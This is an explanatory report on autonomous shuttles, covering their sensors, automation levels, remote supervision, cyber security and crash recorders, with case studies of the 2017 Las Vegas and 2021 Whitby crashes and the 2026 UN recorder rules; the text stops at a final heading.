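# Recording, remote supervision and cyber security of autonomous shuttles

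## What an autonomous shuttle is and why it is recorded, supervised and protected

An autonomous shuttle is a small passenger vehicle driven by software, usually at low speed and along a fixed route. Operators run them on campuses, at airports, and between homes and the nearest hospital or bus stop. A typical model carries eight to fifteen people, and some have no steering wheel or pedals. On most services so far, a trained safety attendant has ridden along, ready to stop the vehicle or take control.

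Operators that are short of drivers would like to run shuttles without an attendant. Besides watching the road, an attendant can tell the police what happened before a crash, steer around a badly parked van, and perhaps notice that a stranger has opened a service panel. Without an attendant, operators rely instead on a recording of what the software detected and did, staff in a control room, and security measures that keep intruders out of the vehicle's computers and radio links.

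### Sensors, map and computers

Shuttle makers now use much the same equipment. *Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (Zhong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes a battery-powered shuttle with eleven seats that ran between two residential communities and a medical centre early in the COVID-19 pandemic. It travelled at no more than 18 km/h and carried about 1,500 passengers in 13 weeks. Each side had a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses.

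The shuttle works out its position in several ways at once because each method fails in some places. Satellite positioning alone is accurate only to within metres, so a fixed base station nearby measures the error in the satellite signals and sends corrections over the mobile network, which improves the accuracy to centimetres. Wheel odometry measures how fast the wheels turn and at what angle they steer. It needs no outside signal, but its small errors add up, so it is useful only over short stretches. The software also matches the lidar's current picture to a stored three-dimensional map. Staff make this map beforehand by driving the route manually, and editors then draw the permitted driving line on it. Matching can fail where a construction fence or parked cars have changed the scene. Olivier Pairot, marketing director of the French maker EasyMile, told the trade magazine UST that open,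 flat ground is also difficult because too few surfaces reflect the laser (*EasyMile EZ10 autonomous shuttle*, 2020).

In the pilot project that Zhong and colleagues describe, interruptions in satellite positioning often triggered emergency braking without warning. One such stop threw a standing passenger off balance and caused minor injuries, even though the passenger was holding a support ring.

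UST reported that EasyMile's EZ10 also has an inertial unit, which senses acceleration and rotation, and a separate set of lidars and radars that only scan for obstacles. Different teams wrote the driving software and the safety software, so that the two are less likely to contain the same mistake, and each runs on its own computer. About 20 computers may share the vehicle's internal network, and a mobile connection links the vehicle to EasyMile's servers. *Autonom® Shuttle Evo 3*, a product page from Navya, another French maker, lists nearly the same sensors and an online platform for managing the fleet.

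### What Level 4 means

Most of the industry describes automation using the levels, from 0 to 5, set by the engineering body SAE International. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) sets out the definitions. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system (the hardware and software together) performs the whole driving task, from monitoring the road and planning manoeuvres to steering, braking and accelerating. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over. A Level 4 system must manage its own failures and bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash.

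Level 4 applies only inside an operational design domain, the set of places and conditions for which the maker designed the system. European Commission guidelines require the maker to specify at least the road types, geographical area, weather and light conditions, and speed range. The system must also detect whether it is within those limits and operate only there.

Mcity, a test centre at the University of Michigan, shows how narrow a domain can be. Its two Navya shuttles began carrying passengers in June 2018 on a loop of about one mile. Mcity looked for roads where other traffic kept to 25 miles per hour and no slope exceeded 10 percent, and it ruled out snow and heavy rain. Attendants shut the service down once the windscreen wipers had to run continuously. That rule is sensible, but it relies on a person on board. Without one, the software or somebody in a control room has to judge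 the rain.

### Services by late 2026

Regulators have allowed shuttles to run without an attendant on short routes for some years. In 2021, EasyMile obtained permission in France for a fixed 600-metre route on a public road (Euronews, 2021). Later claims to be the first in Europe therefore need some care. Tu.no's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026) makes such a claim for Stavanger, where the Norwegian road authority cleared an eight-metre bus from the Turkish maker Karsan to run without a safety driver. According to the article, a representative of the authorities will stay on board to help passengers.

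Airports are a popular place to start driverless shuttle services because they control their own roads. In *Zürich Airport deploys L4 autonomous shuttle*, Borrás (2026) reported that two shuttles began running there in September with no safety driver, at first without passengers, while staff watched from a remote cockpit. AviationPros' *Autonomous Shuttles Begin Driverless Airside Operations at Tallinn Airport* describes a service that already carries maintenance workers between hangars. Navya advertises driving without an operator only on closed sites.

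Elsewhere, most services are still trials. Japan had issued 12 permits for Level 4 services by May 2026, according to デジタル社会推進会議's *モビリティ・ロードマップ 2026* (2026), a transport plan from the Japanese government's digital council. More than 60 places in Japan held trials of automated buses, lorries or cars in the 2025 fiscal year, most of them brief or confined to a small area. In many of the 13 districts that the government chose for early commercial service, people still had to take over at station forecourts, at right turns across traffic and around parked cars. Japan plans to begin testing driverless buses for public transit in fiscal 2027; earlier tests used small vehicles or kept a driver on board, according to The Straits Times' *Japan to test driverless buses for public transit from fiscal year 2027* (2026). In Munich, selected passengers have begun riding an automated bus on the regular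 line 178, but inSüdthüringen's *Autonomes Fahren* reports that German tests still have safety staff on board. Robotaxis are well ahead of these buses and shuttles. They carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel in several American and Chinese cities, so some of the best evidence on remote supervision comes from them.

### From a laser echo to the brake

If a pedestrian steps into the lane 10 metres in front of a shuttle travelling at 18 km/h (5 metres per second), the software goes through a series of steps between the first laser echo and braking. A recorder could store data from each step.

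| Step | Result in this example | What a recorder could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | Lidar points and camera images | Raw data with exact times; sensor faults |
| Object detection | A pedestrian, 10 metres ahead | Type, position, speed and confidence score of each object |
| Prediction | The pedestrian will stay in the lane | Predicted movements and their probabilities |
| Path planning | Stop before reaching the pedestrian | The chosen path, the rejected ones, and the reason for rejecting them |
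| Brake command | Brake firmly | The command, its time, its origin and the actual loss of speed |

Ochs, Yazgan and colleagues (2024) built a shuttle and two sensor-equipped bus stops for a trade fair, and describe these steps in detail in *Empowering Autonomous Shuttles with Next-Generation Infrastructure*. At the bus stops, a trained model assigned every lidar point to a category. Other programs removed the fixed background, grouped the remaining points into objects and numbered each object so that the system could track it over time. The shuttle combined the bus stops' detections with its own, predicted where each obstacle would go and planned a path around it. It had one planner for higher speeds and another for tight turns. A switching program chose between them by priority, provided that the new path arrived in time and lined up with the old one. An investigator would want to know which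 planner was in charge at a given moment, and speed and brake data alone would not show this.

If the whole chain takes half a second, the shuttle covers 2.5 metres before the brakes act. At a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs another 5 metres to stop, so it halts 2.5 metres short of the pedestrian. If detection comes one second later, the shuttle is still moving at about 13 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian. The log of commands contains the same firm braking in both cases. It may show that the braking came late, but not whether the lidar missed the pedestrian, the detection program misclassified the pedestrian as something harmless, or the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would return to the pavement.

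In the pilot by Zhong and colleagues, steam rose from manholes on cold days, and the lidar-based detection treated it as a solid object, so the shuttle repeatedly braked and accelerated. Another time, the shuttle stopped correctly for a fallen traffic cone, then moved off and crushed it. The operators thought the cone had dropped into a blind spot. A command log would show braking followed by acceleration in both cases, so only a record of the detected objects could be used to distinguish the steam from the cone.

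Even a recorded list of objects doesn't explain why a neural network chose each label. The network learns from examples and computes its answer from a very large number of learned numerical weights. A recorder can store the label "steam" and a confidence score, but no written rule explains the label to someone examining it afterwards. Japan's digital council, デジタル社会推進会議, compares three designs on this point. Hand-written rules for prediction and planning are fairly clear and easier to check. Some makers replace these rules with learned modules. In an end-to-end system, a single model handles everything from perception to control, and the council notes that critics single out this design as hard to examine after the event. It may not even produce a separate list of objects to record. To reconstruct such a decision, an investigator would probably need the raw sensor data and the exact version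 of the software to rerun the same moment.

Raw video and lidar data take up a lot of storage, so makers have to choose what to keep and for how long. The United Nations rules of 2026 partly determine that choice.

### When a van blocks the lane

The shuttle in the pilot by Zhong and colleagues could not drive around an obstacle in its lane, such as a stopped delivery van. It followed a fixed line, and its sensors did not reach far enough to rule out an oncoming car. It had to wait until the van left or the attendant drove past by hand. Before switching the software back on, the attendant had to bring the shuttle within three metres of its route and within 10 degrees of the right direction.

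When no staff are on board, the control room can respond in three ways. Under remote monitoring, control room staff see on the video that the shuttle has stopped. They may speak to the passengers or phone the van's owner, but they do not give the vehicle any instructions.

Under remote assistance, a staff member gives the shuttle information or advice, such as permission to pass the van or a suggested path around it. The shuttle's software still does the driving and must brake for an oncoming car. The Stavanger service uses this approach. Tu.no reports that the bus needs permission from the control centre to change lanes or overtake, and that operators follow it through cameras over a 5G network. Because the software keeps driving, a reply that takes several seconds does little harm beyond the delay, provided the shuttle waits somewhere safe.

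Remote driving means that a person steers, brakes and accelerates from a distance, in real time. Latency, the delay between sending a signal and its arrival, therefore affects safety. If the picture takes a tenth of a second to reach the driver and the command takes another tenth to return, a shuttle at 18 km/h has moved a metre, before counting the driver's reaction time. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that remote driving also changes the level of automation. A Level 4 vehicle stays at that level when it receives remote assistance, but drops to Level 1 or 2 while a person drives it remotely.

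The line between remote assistance and remote driving is not always clear. Suppose a shuttle stops for a plastic bag and a remote worker tells the software that the object is harmless. SAE lists classifying objects as an example of assistance, yet recognising objects is part of the driving task, which a Level 4 system is supposed to perform itself. Bogdoll and colleagues noted this contradiction but still counted such help as Level 4 or 5. They also found that companies use many names for the same work, so a word like "teleoperation" in a press release may mean either assistance or driving. Borrás, for example, writes that Zürich has remote monitoring with teleoperation "as needed", which does not make clear whether anyone there can steer a vehicle remotely.

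### Ways into the vehicle

An attacker could try to affect a shuttle through any of these routes:

- Sensors. Someone near the road can send out false signals that a sensor or receiver accepts as real, such as laser pulses that resemble an obstacle or radio signals that imitate satellites. Engineers call this spoofing, and it requires no access to the vehicle's computers.
- The mobile link. It carries video out and brings instructions and positioning corrections in. Jamming it may strand a shuttle, and forged messages could do worse.
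- The update server. A malicious update could reach a whole fleet. In 2020 EasyMile did not yet install upgrades over the internet, mainly for security reasons. According to UST, it sent a technician with a secure computer to load them on site.
- The control room. A stolen password may give an outsider the same powers as the staff. Through Navya's platform, for instance, staff can monitor, control and configure vehicles from anywhere.
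- Physical ports. Passengers may ride alone, within reach of a socket meant for maintenance. EasyMile deactivates USB ports and Wi-Fi routers.
- Roadside communication. The shuttle of Ochs and colleagues receives the state of a crossing signal by radio, with no need for a camera to read it, and roadside sensors report pedestrians whom its own sensors cannot detect. A false "go" signal or an invented pedestrian could affect its driving directly.

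An attacker who gets in by one route does not necessarily gain control of the brakes. In the EZ10, sensors may exchange messages only with the central computer, so a compromised lidar cannot pass commands to other components. This design relies heavily on the central computer, which EasyMile protects most strongly.

### How recording, supervision and security depend on one another

Control room staff know only what they receive over the shuttle's data link. In Japanese trials, the mobile signal was too weak for steady monitoring on some stretches of route, and デジタル社会推進会議 expects more trouble where several vehicles send video at once or a route runs through mountains. The council wants one person to watch several shuttles, and eventually dozens, which makes both problems more pressing. In 2020, the EZ10 responded to three to five seconds without contact by driving on to the next planned stop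 and waiting there. This handles a lost connection reasonably well, but it would not help against an attacker who kept the connection alive and replaced the live picture with an old one. A supervisor could then approve an overtaking manoeuvre based on an outdated view of the road.

After a crash, therefore, an investigator needs records of what the supervisor saw and did and what the vehicle did, with some assurance that nobody has edited them. A tamper-evident log provides that assurance. In one common method, the recorder stores a short code with each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous code. If someone later changes a single brake command, the stored codes from that point on no longer match those recalculated from the log. An intruder with full control of the recorder could replace all the codes, so the recorder should also send the latest one to a computer outside the vehicle,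 usually over the same mobile link.

Security staff also depend on records. An EasyMile engineer told UST that if a lidar should send about 50 messages a second and the network suddenly carries 100, something is wrong. A system that checks the rate in real time might raise an alarm. If it misses the change and nobody has stored the message rates, the intrusion leaves no trace, and a later crash may look like an ordinary software fault.

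Recording more data also adds risk, because every device wired into the driving system could introduce faults or give attackers a way in. For safety reasons, Mcity ruled out any connection to the sensors that its shuttles used for driving and fitted its own cameras and motion sensors. Its recorder could therefore show how a shuttle moved and what was around it, but not what Navya's software had detected. Mcity's plan for responding to a crash included asking Navya to retrieve that data.

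Such a request depends on the manufacturer's cooperation. The manufacturer of the shuttle that Zhong and colleagues studied refused to disclose its operating data, so the researchers had to rely on what the attendants had seen. They would not have had these observations if the shuttle had run without an attendant.

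## Two shuttle crashes and what their records showed, Las Vegas 2017 and Whitby 2021

On 8 November 2017, a delivery truck reversed into an autonomous shuttle in downtown Las Vegas, displacing a body panel and scuffing one of the truck's tyres. In 2021, a shuttle returning to storage in Whitby, Canada, hit a tree, and its safety attendant suffered life-threatening injuries. The Las Vegas crash was less serious but has a much better public record. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, set out the evidence in *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (2019). The NTSB investigated such a minor collision because the technology was new, phys.org reported in *Feds* (2019). The public record of the Whitby crash consists mostly of short statements from the police and local government.

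### Las Vegas: eleven seconds at a standstill

The shuttle was a Navya Arma, which had no steering wheel or pedals. Keolis North America, a public transport company, ran it on a 0.6-mile loop with only right turns. The crash happened on the first day of public rides, with seven passengers and an attendant on board.

When the shuttle turned onto South 6th Street, a truck was backing into an alley ahead. According to Navya's incident report, the shuttle's sensors detected the truck at 45 metres and tracked it from then on. The shuttle began to brake at 30 metres. Navya had programmed it to stop 3 metres from any obstacle in its path. At 3.1 metres, when the shuttle was barely moving, the attendant pressed an emergency stop button. He and the passengers then waved at the truck driver, who kept reversing. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's right front tyre struck it.

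The distances show that the software did nearly all of the braking. When the attendant pressed the button, the shuttle was travelling at 0.25 metres per second and was within 10 centimetres of its programmed stopping point. A log showing only that the brakes came on would not have established whether the software or the attendant stopped the shuttle.

The truck driver said in an interview that he had delivered in the area for at least 15 years, knew that the shuttle drove itself, and had seen it halfway down the street. He assumed it would stop a "reasonable" distance away. He then watched the parked cars on his other side and waited for a pedestrian to clear the alley. When he looked right again, his truck was hitting the shuttle. Investigators later put the truck back in position beside objects of the shuttle's height and width, and found that parts of these objects were visible from the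 driver's seat. The official cause included what the driver expected the shuttle to do, which no recorder on the shuttle could have captured.

### What each source held

Investigators could draw on several sets of data, held by two companies.

| Source | What it held | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Two onboard computers | Driving mode, vehicle data, sensor data and camera video, with room for at least 12 hours | Part of Navya's vehicle, which Keolis operated |
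| The shuttle's three cameras | Two outside views and one inside view, without sound | The same; the shuttle's computer stored the images |
| DriveCam, a separate windscreen recorder | 12 seconds of video facing forward and inward, with sound | Keolis, which had installed it; the data stayed on the device |
| Incident report | Distances, the speed when the attendant pressed the button, and the 11-second wait | Navya, which wrote it |
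| Control centre in Lyon | Live vehicle data and video | Navya; the NTSB mentions no recording made there |

The investigators checked Navya's report against the video. The clip from the shuttle's rear-facing camera lasts 33 seconds, and the impact shakes the picture 25 seconds in. If the shuttle waited 11 seconds, as Navya reported, it stopped about 14 seconds into the clip, which therefore includes the final approach and the whole wait. On the DriveCam recording, the crash is audible after 6 seconds, so that clip begins about 5 seconds after the shuttle stopped and covers only the last 6 seconds of the wait. The NTSB concluded that the two sets of video confirmed Navya's account.

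That conclusion looks sound for the stop and the wait, but weaker for the detection distance. Video can show that a truck was in the street, but not when the software first registered it as an obstacle. The sensor data on the onboard computers might have settled this, but the NTSB describes reviewing images and sound, and it attributes the 45-metre figure to Navya. The DriveCam, the only recorder outside Navya's own system, covered the least time.

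The brief also gives the range of the shuttle's lidars as 40 metres under ideal conditions, although Navya reported the first detection at 45 metres. It does not explain the difference. The braking is not in doubt, since it began at 30 metres, within that range, but anyone who wanted to use the 45-metre figure to judge the sensors would first have to check the raw data. The brief also misdates some of the attendant's training, placing it in January 2018, two months after the crash. Readers can check details like these against the interview transcripts, manuals and police reports in the NTSB's public docket.

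### A recorder that waits for a jolt

The DriveCam saved data only after a trigger, such as a loss of 9 miles per hour within one second or a sideways acceleration of 0.4 g. It then kept vehicle data from 10 seconds before the event to 10 seconds after it. Such thresholds make sense on a bus or truck at city speeds, where they separate violent manoeuvres from ordinary driving, but they exclude almost everything that happens on a slow shuttle.

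The Las Vegas shuttle could travel at no more than 25 km/h. Braking smoothly from that speed over the 27 metres between the start of braking and the programmed stopping point would slow it by only about 2 miles per hour each second, less than a quarter of the threshold. The emergency button could not have triggered the recorder either, because the shuttle was moving at only about half a mile per hour by then. In the earlier example of a pedestrian stepping into the lane, firm braking at 2.5 metres per second squared slows the shuttle by 5.6 miles per hour in a second, which is also below the threshold, so the shuttle could hit the pedestrian without the braking triggering the recorder. A shuttle at 25 km/h would reach the sideways threshold only in a bend with a radius of about 12 metres or less, and it would normally slow down for a corner that tight.

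The collision was gentle. The truck took 11 seconds to close a gap of about 3 metres to the stationary shuttle, an average of roughly 1 km/h. According to the interior video, the attendant set off Keolis's DriveCam recorder when he hit the window with his palm to get the driver's attention. If he had only waved, the recorder would probably have saved nothing, and investigators would have had no sound and no video from any source other than Navya's system.

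A more sensitive trigger would have solved only part of the problem. If the impact had started the recording and the device had kept the preceding 10 seconds, the data would still have missed the shuttle's braking, because the shuttle had stopped 11 seconds before the impact. An investigator would have seen a stationary shuttle and a reversing truck, but could not have told whether the shuttle had stopped in good time or at the last moment.

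The onboard computers avoided this problem by recording everything continuously. This record also covers near misses, and it would let an investigator compare the shuttle's braking for the truck with its braking for other obstacles that morning. However, storage is limited. The NTSB gives the capacity as at least 12 hours and does not say what happened once the computers were full, but many recorders overwrite their oldest data. The shuttle stayed in service after the crash, and investigators first examined it three days later. Somebody had evidently saved the footage by then; otherwise, normal running might have erased it.

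Continuous recording also has to be frequent enough. Mondaq's *Ontario's 10 Year Automated Commercial Vehicle Pilot Program Now Underway* says that each automated truck in the pilot must carry a device that records speed, date and time at least every five minutes. This may be enough to show that a truck was speeding on a long trip, but a shuttle at 20 km/h covers almost 1.7 kilometres in five minutes. The whole Las Vegas event, from first detection to impact, would most likely have fallen between two entries.

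A sensible shuttle design would probably combine the two methods. The vehicle would continuously log its speed, driving mode, commands and detected objects, and save raw video and lidar data only around particular events. Even without a jolt, a press of the emergency button, a call to the control centre, or an obstacle that keeps approaching a stationary shuttle could trigger a recording, and any of these triggers would have recorded the Las Vegas collision. TRL's *Minimum Dataset Specification*, a British study of what low-speed automated vehicles should record, recommends trigger thresholds and data to keep for each approach to monitoring, but suggests wider consultation before anyone adopts them.

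### The stored controller and the centre in Lyon

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver backing into the alley and expecting the shuttle to stop far enough away for him to finish. It also found that a contributing cause was the attendant not being in a position to take manual control in an emergency. Las Vegas police cited the truck driver for improper backing because the alley was one-way and exit-only.

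To drive the shuttle manually, the attendant needed a hand-held controller, which was in an enclosed space at one end of the passenger compartment. The controller also operated the horn, so he could not sound it quickly. He could press the emergency stop button, which turned off the motor and applied three kinds of brakes, but that was no help because the shuttle was already stationary in the truck's path.

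The contributing cause is open to argument. The attendant told investigators that he had thought about switching to manual mode but had very little time, and that the mode was not designed or intended for emergencies. Keolis's policy was consistent with this. Yet when Keolis applied to bring the shuttle into the country, it told the federal road safety regulator that trained drivers would always be placed where they could take control if needed. That was hardly true with the controller packed away. It is uncertain whether the attendant could have reversed the shuttle out of the way in 11 seconds, but he could surely have used the horn if he had been holding the controller. After the crash, Keolis told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available.

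Staff at Navya's control centre in Lyon were on duty around the clock and could watch the shuttle's data and video live. They could also have driven it remotely, but never did because the network delay made this unsafe. The attendant could call them through an intercom. The brief does not mention a call or whether anyone in Lyon was watching at the time, and 11 seconds is little time to explain the problem over an intercom. Without an attendant, the shuttle would have needed either software that could sound the horn or back away by itself, or a supervisor who was already watching and could do so remotely.

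According to all the published data, the shuttle detected the truck, slowed down and stopped at the set distance, as Navya had programmed it to do. Because the records were good enough to establish this, the inquiry moved on to whether stopping and waiting was an adequate response to a vehicle that kept coming.

### Whitby: the driving mode as evidence

The Whitby pilot used two Olli shuttles made by the American company Local Motors. The Canadian firm AutoGuardian by SmartCone operated them on a six-kilometre loop from the town's railway station. Before the service opened, Connect Whitby's *Project FAQs* said that the shuttle would travel at no more than 20 km/h, that an attendant could take control at any time, and that the vehicle would brake at once if it lost contact with its automated driving equipment.

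At about 3.50 p.m. on 16 December 2021, one of the shuttles was heading back to storage with only its 23-year-old attendant on board. It went out of control, crossed the oncoming lane, left the road and hit a tree, according to police (Today's Northumberland, *Durham Police*, 2022). The attendant, an AutoGuardian employee, later left hospital and was expected to recover fully.

Global News reported that police gave their main finding on 5 January, which was that the shuttle had been in manual mode before and during the collision and "therefore" the hazard protections designed for autonomous mode were disabled. The word "therefore" suggests that police inferred the state of the protections from the driving mode and may not have had a separate record of it. Durham Region's *Transit Executive Committee Agenda* (2022) repeated the finding in softer terms, saying that the systems "were not engaged".

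This fact strongly shaped public accounts of the crash. In *What autonomous shuttle setbacks in Whitby and Toronto tell us about safety* (Yakub, 2022), a spokesperson for the region said that the collision avoidance technology had not failed. AutoGuardian's chief executive, Tenille Houston, blamed operator error, saying the attendant had not followed the training exactly. AutoGuardian had trained and employed the attendant, so it had an interest in whether people blamed the individual, the training or the vehicle.

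If the police were right that the shuttle was in manual mode, the automated driving system was not steering when the shuttle left the road. That is strong evidence against a steering error by the system. The attendant may have steered badly or driven too fast, or a fault in the steering, brakes or manual controls may have sent the shuttle along the same path. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would want the attendant's steering and brake commands, the vehicle's response and its speed. Neither the region's report nor the closing statement from Durham Region Transit (2022) gives any of these.

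Speed may matter more than the 20 km/h limit suggests. Toronto was testing an Olli 2.0 from the same maker with the same operator, and according to the City of Toronto's *West Rouge Automated Shuttle Trial Case Study* (2022), that vehicle could reach 20 km/h in automated mode and 40 km/h when a person drove it. If the Whitby shuttle had the same limits, switching to manual both doubled its top speed and removed its automatic protections. Some protections may need to be off in manual mode, because attendants use it to get around obstacles and into tight parking spaces, where a system that brakes for every nearby object would leave the vehicle stuck. But attendants don't need all protections off on a public road, and they could still park with a lower speed limit in manual mode.

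The recorder has to store the mode at impact and every earlier change of mode, with the exact time of each change, who or what initiated it, and any warning that came first. If the software failed in a bend and the attendant took the controls one second before the crash, a log of only the mode at impact would show "manual" and wrongly implicate the attendant. The police said that the shuttle was in manual mode before the crash as well as at impact, which makes a last-second handover unlikely. However, the published accounts do not give the time spent in manual mode or the source of the finding, which could be an onboard log, the position of a switch or the attendant's own account.

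Ontario's regulation for testing automated vehicles, *Pilot Project* (Government of Ontario, 2015), treats a person in the driver's seat as the driver whether or not the automated system is engaged. The mode record could therefore help explain why a test vehicle crashed, but it would not affect who was legally driving it.

Even the pilot's basic statistics don't separate autonomous from manual driving. Durham Region Transit reported that the shuttles had covered 2,390 kilometres "in both autonomous and manual mode", including set-up time, and had carried more than 250 passengers. Without separate totals, nobody can calculate the rate of problems per kilometre in either mode. Toronto later concluded that a planned mix of manual and automated driving might suit vehicles that cannot handle every part of a route. If other cities use such a mix, they will need to publish the distance driven in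 each mode.

### After the manufacturer closed

Local Motors closed on 14 January 2022, less than a month after the crash. According to electrive's *Local Motors closes before e-shuttle Olli takes off* (2022), the company made no official announcement, but employees reported the closure on LinkedIn and pointed to a lack of capital. The region described the closure as unrelated to the crash. The closure ended the pilot because Local Motors both made and owned the vehicles, a transit official told the committee, according to minutes published by Durham Region (2022).

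The police investigation was still open on 2 February, when the partners announced that the Whitby and Toronto trials were over (Rodrigues, 2022, *Whitby & Rouge Hill GO autonomous shuttles pilot projects ending*). The labour ministry had also been investigating. Either authority may have copied data from the shuttle, but the statements do not mention it. Durham Region Transit said only that the project partners were compiling "specific insights and data".

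Ontario's regulation set strict rules for keeping records. The owner had to report any collision within 10 days, including its apparent cause and any injuries. It also had to keep every record relating to its use of automated vehicles until three years after the regulation ends. The regulation is currently due to end in October 2027, so the duty runs until October 2030, and the minister can demand the records until then. The regulation also requires the owner of a vehicle built as an automated one to be its original manufacturer. The duty to keep the Whitby records therefore fell on Local Motors, and the regulation has no provision for who takes over the duty when a company closes.

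The collision report was due by 26 December, before the closure, so the province should have it, though it would be a summary written by the company. The regulation requires the owner to keep whatever records exist but does not specify any data that a shuttle must record. Ontario's newer truck programme is a little stricter because it requires a recording device and two years' storage, but this is also of little use if nobody is left to provide the data.

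The original data may have been more at risk than the paperwork. The City of Toronto advised future projects to plan for vehicle storage and an internet connection for uploads, which suggests that its Olli sent data out after returning from the road. If the Whitby shuttles worked the same way, the data from 16 December were still on board when the shuttle hit the tree. The data might also have been hard to read without the manufacturer's help. The Toronto project's vendors included a third company, Robotics Research, so the knowledge needed to interpret such data may have been spread across several firms.

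The vehicle itself may not stay available either. Under Transport Canada's *Guidelines for testing automated driving systems in Canada*, a test vehicle that entered the country under a temporary exemption must leave or be destroyed when the permission expires, unless a museum or educational institution takes it. The American permission for the Las Vegas shuttle carried a similar condition. In March 2022, Local Motors' remaining assets, including some automated shuttles, went up for auction as is in Tennessee, according to InsideHook. It isn't clear whether the Whitby vehicles were among them. The buyer of a used shuttle could also get its stored data and would have no obvious reason to keep that data.

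Even after a thorough investigation by a public agency, an injured passenger who sues in the US needs the underlying recordings or testimony, because US law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. In the Whitby case, the company that the claimant might have to ask for this evidence no longer exists.

Regulators could close most of this gap without new technology. They could require the operator to give an independent body a complete copy of the onboard data within days of any serious crash, along with the software needed to read it. The approval to test could also name a second custodian, such as the transit agency, which would receive regular copies and take over the legal duty to keep them if the manufacturer closed. This would require some storage and an agreement on trade secrets, which is easier to negotiate while the manufacturer is still in business.

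## What the United Nations rules of 2026 require a driverless vehicle to record

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Forum is a United Nations body in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles. The rules consist of two closely matched texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both cover an automated driving recorder, which the UN calls a Data Storage System for Automated Driving.

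Records matter more under these rules than under most vehicle regulations, because an authority that approves a shuttle largely on its maker's evidence needs some way to check later how the shuttle behaved. Japan's representative explained when presenting the drafts in March that they rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring in service, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

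### Who has to comply, and from when

Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. After the World Forum's vote in June, the United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will be considered adopted and take effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, expected it to take effect in late 2026 or early 2027 (*Shaping the standard*, 2026), but only early 2027 is still possible.

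The regulation will apply in every country that belongs to the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement, except those that object or give notice that they will not apply it yet. Countries that apply it recognise one another's type approvals. In practice, the recording duty applies to manufacturers that seek approval under No. 185, not to shuttles already in service. Approval does not by itself permit anyone to run a shuttle on a particular street.

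The Global Technical Regulation is for countries outside the 1958 agreement, including the United States, Canada and China. A country that votes for such a regulation must begin the process of turning it into national law, but the regulation doesn't bind manufacturers there until that process ends. The American road safety regulator is still working on voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists data capture and reporting among the possible chapters and gives July 2027 as the end of the comment period.

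Shuttles fall within the scope of No. 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers passenger vehicles of categories M1 to M3, goods vehicles of categories N1 to N3, and the light categories L6 and L7. Category M2 is for vehicles with more than eight passenger seats and a maximum weight of five tonnes, and would include most of the shuttles described so far. A heavier bus, such as an eight-metre one, normally belongs to M3.

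### Logged events and fourteen seconds of images

For most of a journey, the recorder only has to log events and their times. Examples in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* include someone switching the automated driving function on or off, the vehicle leaving its operational design domain, and the vehicle beginning a fallback response to a problem. When a triggering event such as a collision occurs, the recorder must also store time-series data, meaning repeated measurements over a short period, including the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors.

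Images are part of this second set of data. The draft sent to the World Forum in March had a blank where it should have stated whether a vehicle had to record them. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the April correction, which made images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. A UN working party adopted that change in May, in time for the June vote.

At 18 km/h a shuttle covers 35 metres in seven seconds, so the images would normally include its whole approach to a pedestrian. They would not have included the braking in Las Vegas, because the shuttle had been standing for 11 seconds when the truck hit it.

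The value of the images also depends on their resolution. The programme for *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (2026), a talk given at Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo the day after the vote, described the resolution needed as an open question. If a camera has a 100-degree field of view, a pedestrian half a metre wide and 20 metres away is about 9 pixels wide in an image 640 pixels across, and about 27 in one 1,920 pixels across. An investigator might find a person in either image, but could probably tell only from the second whether the person was facing the shuttle or about to step off the kerb.

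The group that drafted the provisions worked on images and on data about what the software had detected. In February 2026 it approved definitions for detected objects and recording parameters, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An investigator would need this kind of data to tell the steam from the fallen cone in the pilot described earlier, but an end-to-end system may be unable to supply it. In October, Japan proposed that the UN group on automated driving identify the issues with such systems before considering changes to the regulation.

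### What binds and what only advises

The recorder provisions were not binding at first. In June 2025 the World Forum endorsed a guidance document on recorders and asked its secretariat to publish it as a reference, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025). By January 2026 the drafting group had moved the material into Annex 8 of the draft UN regulation and Annex 6 of the global one, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*. The group later added general requirements to the main text. An annex is part of a UN regulation, so a manufacturer that wants approval under No. 185 has to meet the annex's requirements.

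A separate Guidance and Interpretation Document went to the World Forum in November 2026. It helps manufacturers and authorities apply both sets of rules in the same way, but its recommendations are not binding. According to the summary of its recorder section in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the data may be stored on the vehicle or elsewhere, but must be readily available through an interface that follows a publicly available standard. The document recommends internationally recognised standards. A manufacturer that chose a less familiar public standard could presumably still comply, but investigators would need a tool to read it.

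It is still unsettled what a vehicle must record after it reaches a minimal risk condition or leaves its operational design domain. A British paper of September 2026 raises both questions and offers three possible answers to the second. This matters in practice for a shuttle without an attendant, because passengers may open the doors, or a supervisor may send it off again, some minutes after the stop that started the incident.

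### How the other recording rules compare

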